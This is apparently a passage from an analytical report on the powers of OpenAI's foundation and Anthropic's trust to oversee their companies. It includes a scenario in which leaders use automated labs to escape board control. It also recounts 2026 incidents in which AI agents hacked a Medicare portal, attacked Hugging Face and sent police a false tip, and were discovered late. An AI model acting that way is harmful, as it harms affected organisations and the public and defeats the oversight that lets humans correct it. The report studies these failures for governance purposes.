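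Microsoft's influence is easier to trace. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had invested $13 billion and that Nadella openly backed Altman. Microsoft also supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI needed. Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but its job offer gave employees who were threatening to resign a place to go together. Without the offer, many could still have found work separately, and Murati feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk, but they could not have counted on staying together under Altman.

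The offer also showed a limit on what any such board can do. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. By his account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible position for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, and a board unwilling to lose the company has little to bargain with. But the directors could have sacrificed OpenAI without stopping the work that worried them, because the researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, which had no non-profit above it.

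Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, concludes from the episode that mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. That is right for a board facing a united workforce that could work elsewhere. But not every board must lose, since directors with a willing successor and better evidence would have had a fair chance of dividing the staff. The employees' ability to leave together was probably the most important cause of the board's defeat, while Microsoft made that ability much more dangerous and the share sale gave employees another reason to use it. This case alone cannot settle how the causes rank, because all these pressures reached the directors within four days.

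### If AI had done most of the work

The employees' threat to resign worked because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems had been doing nearly all the research and engineering, a board in control of the computers and model weights could have accepted 700 resignations and kept the lab running. Microsoft would have gained little by hiring the people who left, and Thrive would have had less leverage over the board through the employees' payouts. Microsoft's computing power would still have mattered, perhaps more than before, because cutting it off could have stopped the lab more surely than the loss of its staff.

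Automating the lab would also have made it much easier for Altman to stay without anyone's support. In 2023 he needed investors and colleagues, so he spent long days on the phone winning them back. With the credentials to an automated lab, he could have kept it running even if every employee had sided with the board.

The directors would probably have known less, too. Murati, the chief technology officer, could testify about the safety review because Altman had to tell her something about it. A leader who can tell an AI system to prepare a release does not need to reassure or mislead a human colleague, so there may be no witness or screenshot. The logs might record the instruction, but only someone with access to them could show it to the board.

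Choosing an interim leader would also be riskier. Murati seems to have rehired Altman within about two days. At an automated lab, an interim chief executive who changed sides could return the old leader's credentials in minutes, without a staff letter. Before voting, the directors would have to find a successor they trusted and engineers willing to cancel the old leader's access while he was still on the video call. Anyone they approached could warn him, and he could then lock the board out first.

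## Governing documents: what the overseers of OpenAI and Anthropic may do

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 governed OpenAI's whole business directly. Their successors at the OpenAI Foundation have narrower powers, which OpenAI negotiated with two American states in October 2025. Anthropic's trustees hold a single special share, and the company planned new voting shares for its founders and employees alongside its stock-market listing, which Stokel-Walker dates to 19 November 2026. The governing documents determine how long the legal steps in the timing condition must take and what management has to tell the overseers, which affects how soon they learn of a problem.

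### Replacing OpenAI's directors

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversaw its restructuring. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and supervises its charities. Delaware's also represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware began a review in October 2024, and a year later both states agreed not to object to a revised plan, subject to conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a six-page agreement dated 27 October, lists California's conditions. Delaware announced a very similar list the next day.

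Under the memorandum, the foundation's power over the commercial company, OpenAI Group, comes from special Class N shares. While the foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. Nobody else can decide to give the shares up. The memorandum sets no notice period for a removal and requires no shareholder vote. OpenAI says the foundation can replace directors "at any time".

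The memorandum does not mention any power to dismiss the chief executive directly. The foundation's board would have to persuade the company's directors to do it, or replace enough of them with people who would. Replacing the directors and dismissing the chief executive could take a single day if the replacements were ready. They might not be, since candidates can drop out late, as one did the day before the Novo Nordisk Foundation's vote in 2025.

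Shareholders other than the foundation can also remove OpenAI's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and former staff who had opposed the original plan, points to a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out its shares and votes. The clause lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They could use this power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

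The threat of removal is small for now. The foundation owned 26% of the company at the restructuring, so if it voted against a removal, supporters would need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7/74), assuming one vote per share. Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could then block the removal by not voting. Even if a removal succeeded, the foundation would choose the replacement. New share issues could reduce the foundation's stake and make removals easier.

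Most of the other protections stop the company from changing the structure without the foundation's consent. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets, alter its governance guidelines or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares that can vote on directors. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. A notice that leaves out required information does not start the 21 days.

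This waiting period applies when the foundation gives up its powers, not when it uses them. It would slow down a chief executive who had persuaded the foundation's board to surrender its rights, but the board could remove directors without waiting.

OpenAI and California could also agree to change the terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was making a stock-market listing difficult. The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own.

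### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's other main power belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee that May, four directors, including Altman, led it, and its task was to make recommendations to the full board. The committee is now part of the foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company board.

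Kolter's committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee therefore does not have to wait for specialists to agree that a model has exceeded a threshold, which could save a lot of time.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against profits. A director who votes for an expensive delay therefore has a good answer to shareholders who complain about the cost.

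Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that there had been no pushback. Management was willing to wait in these cases, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it refused.

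Management makes the first decision about each release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its April 2025 policy for judging whether a model is safe enough, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or someone acting in his place then decides, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can veto that decision, but to do so in time it has to know that the decision is coming.

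OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and had not updated it by September 2026. Not For Private Gain found that it did not reflect OpenAI's division into two entities or the committee's power to stop a deployment. An engineer who followed the framework in an emergency would read that the chief executive decides, and might be slow to accept a contrary order from a foundation committee.

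### Does the power to halt cover training and internal use?

A chief executive who wanted to escape control would have little reason to release the model that made escape possible. The model would be more useful inside the lab, where competitors could not use it and outsiders could not study it. A power that covered only releases would therefore not address the danger of exclusive access that Forethought describes.

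The memorandum mentions only release when it describes what the committee may halt, but other parts support a broader reading. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Development includes training, and deployment includes running a model inside the company. The memorandum also promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Training a model that might be dangerous would seem to be such an action, and so to need the committee's approval.

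There are also good arguments for a narrower reading. The committee may require measures "up to and including" halting a release, which suggests that halting a release is the most drastic measure available, and stopping a training run could cost the company more. Overseeing a company's practices is different from ordering it to stop a particular training run. The approval right also has to match the committee's practice before October 2025, and the public does not know what that practice was.

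The contract and a resolution of 15 September 2024, in which OpenAI's board set out the committee's authority, could settle the matter. OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain called for their release in September 2026, and it had not explained which decisions it counts as relating to safety and security. The committee can certainly halt a release, but it is arguable whether it can halt training or internal use. Management's lawyers could spend days arguing for the narrower reading of its authority while the training run continued.

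OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal use. It also calls on OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of capability in certain areas, including AI research, the area that matters most for runaway progress. But the chief executive makes the decisions under this policy. In May 2026 OpenAI published another policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI can be penalised in California for breaking this second policy, but it applies largely to models deployed outside the company. OpenAI's broadest promises about internal use are therefore in the policy that a chief executive could more easily ignore.

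If the committee turned out to have no power over training, the foundation's board could still replace company directors who refused to stop a dangerous run. This would very likely be legally effective, but it would turn a technical order that management might accept with little resistance into an open fight over who runs OpenAI. The events of 2023 showed how employees and investors may react to such a fight.

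### Two boards with nearly the same members

When OpenAI described its new structure, the foundation's board had eight members, including Altman. All except Kolter also sat on the company board, an arrangement that OpenAI said would avoid "fragmented governance". David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. In September the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Like Kolter, he attends company board meetings as a non-voting observer. If nobody has left, the foundation's board has eleven members, nine of whom are also company directors.

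If that board decides by simple majority, replacing the company's directors takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need four more, all from people who also sit on the company board. Altman would presumably vote against his own removal, so they would have to persuade half of the other eight.

The overlap could make a decision quicker. The nine shared directors make up the company board, and five of them could dismiss the chief executive without using the foundation's powers, again assuming a simple majority. Nobody would have to brief a separate group or wait for it to meet. The disadvantage, as with the Danish banks, is that the same directors may have approved the plan that went wrong. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, so he would be on both sides of any appeal from one to the other.

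Not For Private Gain takes the objection further, arguing that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power over the company board is "effectively meaningless" as a check on management. That power would mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. As a modest remedy, the memorandum requires shared directors to take a yearly course on their two sets of duties, taught by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

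The states also required the foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who served only on its board. Christiano meets Delaware's description, under which at least two directors, including Kolter, must not be on the company board. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current" foundation director besides Kolter, which might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California would have little reason to object to a newcomer with fewer ties to the company's recent decisions, but the strict reading would require one of the directors who sit on both boards to leave the company board.

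Critics and lawyers disagree about how much these powers matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the business. His claim about the record looks too strong, since the directors tried to do so in 2023, although they failed, and Kolter later testified to two formal delays. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected a "pretty active role" for the safety committee.

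Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, but that people who also sit on the company's board will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a large financial stake, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion in September. The foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, and the campaigners worry that this gives overseers a reason to prefer speed.

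Testimony at the Musk trial by Taylor, who chairs both boards, adds to the doubts about how the foundation sees its job. He called the foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to treat this as a full account of his views, but his answer did not describe the foundation as a check on the company.

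OpenAI's overseers have strong legal powers that they can use quickly. But using them would take a majority, and too few may be willing to act against a company they also direct.

The attorneys general could intervene if the overseers neglected their duty. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to. Routine supervision is slow, however. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. An official who relied on the quarterly meetings could learn of a dangerous act up to three months late, unless someone reported it sooner.

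### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of stock. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out the main rights of each class.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
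| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however much new stock Anthropic issues, so all the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9%. The founders therefore don't need large shareholdings to stay in charge. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that they could each give away 98% of their shares and keep their say over the controlling vote. Amazon and Google, two of the investors with the most money at stake, hold Class N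 stock, which carries no ordinary vote.

The founders' power has limits. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the outcome. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

Once it has gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies have often used staggered terms to make hostile takeovers harder, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting.

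The trust's share does not expire. The structure's most important restriction on the founders is that they cannot use their 50.1% to elect or remove the directors the trust chooses.

### Four of seven directors

Before the listing, the trust elected four of Anthropic's seven directors. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust still elects four, but the founders' share now decides the other three seats, so the founders gained control of the seat that investors had filled.

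Four votes out of seven are enough to dismiss a chief executive, stop a training run or restrict a model inside the company, because a company's directors oversee its whole business. In that respect, the trust's route to control reaches further than the written power of OpenAI's safety committee, which covers only releases.

The route has more steps, though. Anthropic's trustees cannot veto a model themselves and must work through directors, who have their own legal duties and do not take orders. If the four directors the trustees can replace all agree with them, those directors can act at their next meeting. If one of the four sides with the other three directors, the vote fails by four to three, and the trustees must replace the dissenter before trying again. They cannot replace the other three, whereas OpenAI's foundation could replace any director who stood in the way.

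In early October 2026 the trust, which was designed to have a majority on the board, had chosen only three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A fourth, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the trust had not filled the seat, according to loops. So for about five months a board vote could have ended in a tie, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive, whom the trust was supposed to check, broke ties.

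The chief executive could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would probably count as one, but a tied proposal would fail anyway for lack of a majority. His casting vote would matter more for a decision about training or release, because he could argue that he had no personal interest in it. loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before the listing, so the tie-break may not have survived. On a full board of seven, it would matter only if a director were absent or abstained, so the trustees can remove most of the risk by filling vacancies promptly.

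The trust itself had an empty seat in late October, with four trustees in place of five. Lichtenberg names them:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a research institute on national security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined in October.

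The four trustees could split two against two, and the trust agreement containing their voting rules had not been published as of early October. None of the four is known primarily for work in AI safety, although the prospectus lists that field first among the trust's intended areas of expertise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs and Fontaine could probably judge a warning about security. But all four would need help to judge whether a model had hidden loyalties, and finding advisers who did not work for Anthropic would make deliberation take longer.

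Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both hold seats that the trust fills, which should help warnings reach people the trustees chose. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, a committee of overseers at least has a written right to intervene.

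### Who can overrule the trust

loops searched the certificate in force in September 2026 for the supermajority power that Anthropic had described in 2023, and found nothing that would let shareholders override the trust. The nearest provision allowed the company to turn the trust's share into ordinary stock, but only if the trust agreed and large majorities of several classes of shareholders did too. loops concluded that the means of ending the arrangement must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

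Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares vote only on certain limited matters, and this appears to be one of them. Mowshowitz's summary doesn't give the majority required. A popular chief executive could defeat the trust fairly easily if a bare majority of employees were enough, but it would be much harder if nine-tenths had to agree.

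Even nine-tenths may be within reach, since over 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave within three days of Altman's dismissal. If Anthropic's staff reacted the same way, they could supply the votes the founders needed without risking their jobs, because Class E shares would give legal force to the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's directors.

The employees' role also gives the trust some protection. Founders who wanted to overrule it would have to explain why to thousands of people, some of whom would ask awkward questions or talk to journalists, so a secret attempt would be almost impossible. This protection should also outlast the employees' power to stop the company by leaving. Automation could remove that power, but those who remained would still have their votes. However, if people lose their shares when they leave, a chief executive could change the electorate by dismissing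 employees.

Timing would probably decide a dispute. Suppose the four directors dismissed the chief executive. If the founders needed three weeks to organise a vote, a successor would have that long to secure the systems. If they could collect consents electronically in a day, the successor might never take control. Before acting, the trustees would want to know how quickly the founders could respond and whether the override could reverse a dismissal or only change who chose directors in future.

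According to the prospectus, if the trust lost its share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to that purpose. According to KSL, Anthropic says it aims to "preserve long-term flexibility". But a duty to balance the mission with other interests does little to constrain directors when nobody independent can remove them for neglecting it.

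### Is Anthropic's trust powerless?

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. Popular AI warns that Anthropic's structure concentrates authority in a small group. Frazier calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees. Their involvement could protect the mission or leave the trustees too close to the people they oversee.

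Lawyers have tended to take the trust more seriously. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents it as Anthropic's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation. Shareholders normally choose such a corporation's directors, but at Anthropic, trustees who own no shares choose most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. This gives them an advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, which has a stake worth almost $200 billion.

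Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq and does not have to follow some of the usual rules on independence. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee. The trust's formal power has thus allowed a member of management to sit on a committee from which other companies might have had to exclude her.

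When the trust's four seats are full and its directors agree, it can bring about the dismissal of the chief executive, and the founders' 50.1% cannot prevent the vote. The critics are therefore wrong if they mean that the trust can do nothing, but they have better reason to doubt that the result would last. The trust also lacks smaller powers that it could use early and often, such as a right to delay one model. Overseers whose main power is to replace directors may wait too long for proof that the situation is serious enough to justify using it.

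### What the overseers have a right to know

OpenAI's memorandum gives Kolter, as chair of the safety committee, the right to attend every meeting of the company board and its committees. He must also receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, and any further information they get about safety and security. Other members of the safety committee do not get these rights under the memorandum. Christiano's position as an observer should let him hear the same discussions, but he does not have the same written guarantee.

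Kolter has the same access to board papers as the company's directors, but this is of little use if management leaves out important facts. If executives tell the directors nothing about an internal model, he has no right to information about it either. In 2022 the members of OpenAI's board had all the rights of directors, yet one of them learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

A less noticed clause could help the foundation much more. It requires the company to provide, free of charge, the research, models, tools and employees that the foundation reasonably needs to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the memorandum lets the foundation's board decide. The foundation could argue that overseeing safety is part of its mission and ask for engineers to test an unreleased model on its behalf. That would give it information that did not come through the chief executive.

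The company could object that the clause exists to support charitable work, and the full services agreement is unpublished. The foundation may also lack the people to use the clause. Part-time directors can demand access to a model, but somebody has to spend days examining it. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The foundation also had no chief executive, although it had been hiring people to give away money.

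The certificate in force before the listing gave Anthropic's trustees a right to advance notice of certain actions. loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Such notice could expose an attempt to move the company's most valuable asset beyond the trust's reach. In neither example would it alert the trustees if a few people used a model to gain power while keeping it inside Anthropic.

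The trust is apparently also party to a voting agreement, which could affect how freely the trustees choose directors. According to loops, it might commit them to particular appointments. Neither this agreement nor the trust agreement had been published by early October, but loops thought the listing might make both public. Outsiders can read a good deal about the trust's share without knowing how the trustees vote or what they have promised.

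### Who can stop what

The table lists the main powers in the order in which overseers, management and shareholders might use them. Except where marked, the entries for OpenAI reflect the October 2025 agreements and those for Anthropic reflect the October 2026 prospectus.

| Who | What they can stop or change | Vote | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model; training and internal use are arguable | Committee decision; voting rule unpublished | None stated |
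| Foundation board | Can replace any company director, and through new directors the chief executive | Foundation board vote | None stated; "at any time" |
| Company board | Can dismiss the chief executive or stop any project | Board vote | Not stated in the memorandum |
| Chief executive | A release, under the Preparedness Framework | His own decision or a delegate's | Follows advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
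| Shareholders | Can remove up to a third of the company's directors in twelve months | Two-thirds | Requires a shareholder vote |
| California's attorney general | Can review, and challenge in court, a change of control or weaker foundation rights | None | 21 days, from the foundation |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can replace four of seven directors | Trustees' vote; rule unpublished in early October 2026 | None stated |
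| Company board | Can dismiss the chief executive or stop training, internal use or release | Four of seven; before the listing, the chief executive broke ties | Not stated in the prospectus summary |
| Co-founders | Can replace the other three directors and block general shareholder proposals | 50.1% through the Class F share, if most founders agree | Requires a shareholder vote |
| Co-founders with employees | Can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading | Founders' share plus employees' Class E votes; Mowshowitz's summary gives no threshold | None given in the same summary |
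| Public shareholders | Nothing alone, unless the founders are divided | At most 49.9% | Requires a shareholder vote |

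## The record of 2026: what overseers and outsiders were told, and when

Zico Kolter's right to see whatever OpenAI's directors see is of little use if nobody inside the company has noticed the problem. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had done things nobody had asked for on other organisations' systems. The dates of these incidents show how long a lab can take to learn what its own systems have done, and are the first real figures to compare with the 14 days assumed in the earlier worked example.

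### Two incidents, each about twelve weeks old

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal, lacked the safeguards typical of public models, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

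Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun that review because in July a group of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating the Medicare breach before giving the Australians a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Anthropic's case was less serious. On 18 July one of its models used a public website to send Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip does not seem to have diverted any police resources. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing other outlets, reports that the company took more than two months to find out. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from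 Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Incident | Event | Discovery inside the company | Notice to overseers | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | By 22 July | Unknown | Unknown | By 22 July |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Between 18 September and 7 October | Unknown | 7 October | 9 October |

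The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and the disclosure date comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The latest possible discovery date for Hugging Face is the date of the press coverage cited in the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card* (2026).

OpenAI told the agency about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. The company took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Anthropic called the police 81 days after the false tip, and nobody at the company knew about the tip for at least the first 62. Both companies took longer to discover what had happened than to report it once they knew.

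The column for overseers is empty because a public announcement does not show when a director or trustee first heard. Kolter might have known about the Medicare breach in August, or he might have learned of it from the newspapers. The difference would matter in the earlier example, in which leaders needed 180 days of ordinary progress to do without their staff and the board needed 13 days to deliberate, vote and enforce its decision. At METR's estimated speed-up factor of 2, the leaders could do without their staff after 90 days. Overseers who learned of the act when OpenAI's security team did would need 67 days in total, and would be in time. If they learned only when the Australians did, they would need 96 days and be too late. At a factor of 10, they would have only 18 days and be too late in both cases.

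These figures come from accidents that nobody in management seems to have planned, and a chief executive who meant to misuse a model would also try to hide the evidence. But a large, deliberate project would be harder to miss than the Medicare breach, which was one event among billions of runs. The attack on Hugging Face was in the news within the month. The table also includes only incidents that somebody eventually found, so it understates the typical delay by an unknown amount.

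### After the notice arrives

OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the agency's cybersecurity team first saw it in a daily check on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The team began validating the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email.

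The message was polite, described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, so a tired official could easily have taken it for a routine report. Nobody involved was trying to obstruct anyone, and a foundation board could lose time in the same way if a warning reached a general mailbox or sat in a long pack of papers. The overseers could prevent this with little effort by naming one person to receive urgent warnings and agreeing with the company's security staff on what counts as urgent.

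The Medicare case also leaves unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew about the breach. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met Altman in early September, about three weeks after the security team learned of it, and later said that Altman had not mentioned it. Either Altman had not heard about the breach, and so could not have told the overseers, or he had heard and did not bring it up. Both possibilities would worry a board that relied on him for information.

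OpenAI deserves some credit for telling Services Australia about the breach, since it could have kept quiet with a fair chance of never being caught. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, so the public generally heard about them months late, but a company that publishes embarrassing incidents is probably also willing to tell its directors about them. These disclosures are weaker evidence that the company would report what concerns a foundation board most, an executive's attempt to escape control, because reporting that would end the executive's career, while reporting an agent's mistake embarrasses management only a little.

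### How Anthropic's trustees work

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to focus on long-range issues, such as making sure that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, adds that the trustees advise the leadership on major decisions, especially about AI's risks and its effects on society.

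According to second-hand accounts, the trustees meet weekly, see Anthropic's leaders as often as every other week and hear about launches in advance. Anthropic's 2023 description gives no meeting schedule, so these figures are best treated as provisional. If they are right, the trustees meet five or six times as often as the Carlsberg Foundation's board and could discuss a warning at a scheduled meeting within a week. That improves on the Danish model, but at a speed-up factor of 10, a week would still bring more than two months of ordinary progress.

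Frequent meetings shorten the wait only for information that somebody already has. Anthropic did not know about the police tip for at least 62 days, so a body that met weekly would have met eight times without being able to learn of it. Advance notice of launches would not cover a model that the company never launched, and the trustees' formal right to notice of certain major corporate actions does not obviously fill that gap.

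The best-known test of the trustees' influence is the release of Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, as Epoch AI recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The trustees reportedly had a part in limiting the release, though this claim is also second-hand. If it is true, they helped bring about a decision that cost the company sales by giving advice, without having to replace any directors. A habit of consulting the trustees would partly make up for the trust's lack of any written power to delay a model.

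But the Mythos decision cannot show that the trustees could overrule management, because management wanted the restriction too. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, notes that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to justify both withholding and releasing powerful models. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed its trustees' advice or the trustees agreed with what it already planned. Stronger evidence would be a case in which executives wanted to go ahead, the trustees objected and the executives gave way, but no such case is on the public record so far.

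Outsiders may never hear of one, because the trust, as loops points out, does not have to make public filings. The trustees do contribute a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress towards its charter. Anthropic plans to publish this report every year. It could help the public judge whether the trustees are independent-minded, but a yearly commentary is far too slow to warn anybody.

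### Who the trustees are

Recent appointments have added experience to the trust, though little of it in AI safety. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that Ben Bernanke had joined. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, when he had to make very large decisions within days and on incomplete information. Few foundation board members have comparable experience. Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn reported on 21 October, helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. He may therefore be readier than most to believe surprising evidence.

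Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. That left three trustees out of five until Stubbs arrived about two months later. During that time, Anthropic discovered the false police tip, prepared its stock-market filing and had an empty seat on its company board that only the trust could fill. Three trustees can decide quickly, perhaps more quickly than five, but they have fewer hours between them to read technical reports. Stan reports that trustees are paid only for their time, which suggests they work part-time.

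Cuéllar's move also raises a question about independence, because overseers who think they may one day want a job at the company have a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. The rule against owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. There is no sign of anything improper, and a former trustee among the executives might even help the trust get straight answers.

Turnover has been high for a body that is supposed to take the long view. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil Shah, the chair, remained in October 2026. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. New trustees need time to learn which executives to question and how to recognize a normal answer. Their obvious contact on the company board is Reed Hastings, whom the trust elected and whom KSL describes as the board's lead independent director. He is not an executive,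 so a trustee could call him without alerting management.

### OpenAI's committee and the model it held back

Less is publicly known about what the Safety and Security Committee has done. The clearest evidence that it uses its powers is still Kolter's testimony in May that it had twice formally asked for a delay. A decision in September could have provided more. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

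Beaumont's report does not mention the committee, which may have demanded the delay, approved it or simply heard about it. If the committee did demand the delay, the public could not tell from the announcement, and employees had no chance to see a foundation committee stop a product and the company comply. Seeing this would have helped prepare them for an emergency, since engineers are more likely to obey a body whose orders they have seen management obey.

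The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The pause came about six weeks after its security team documented the Medicare breach, and after the company disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Nothing public shows whether the overseers asked for the pause or how long they had known about the earlier incidents.

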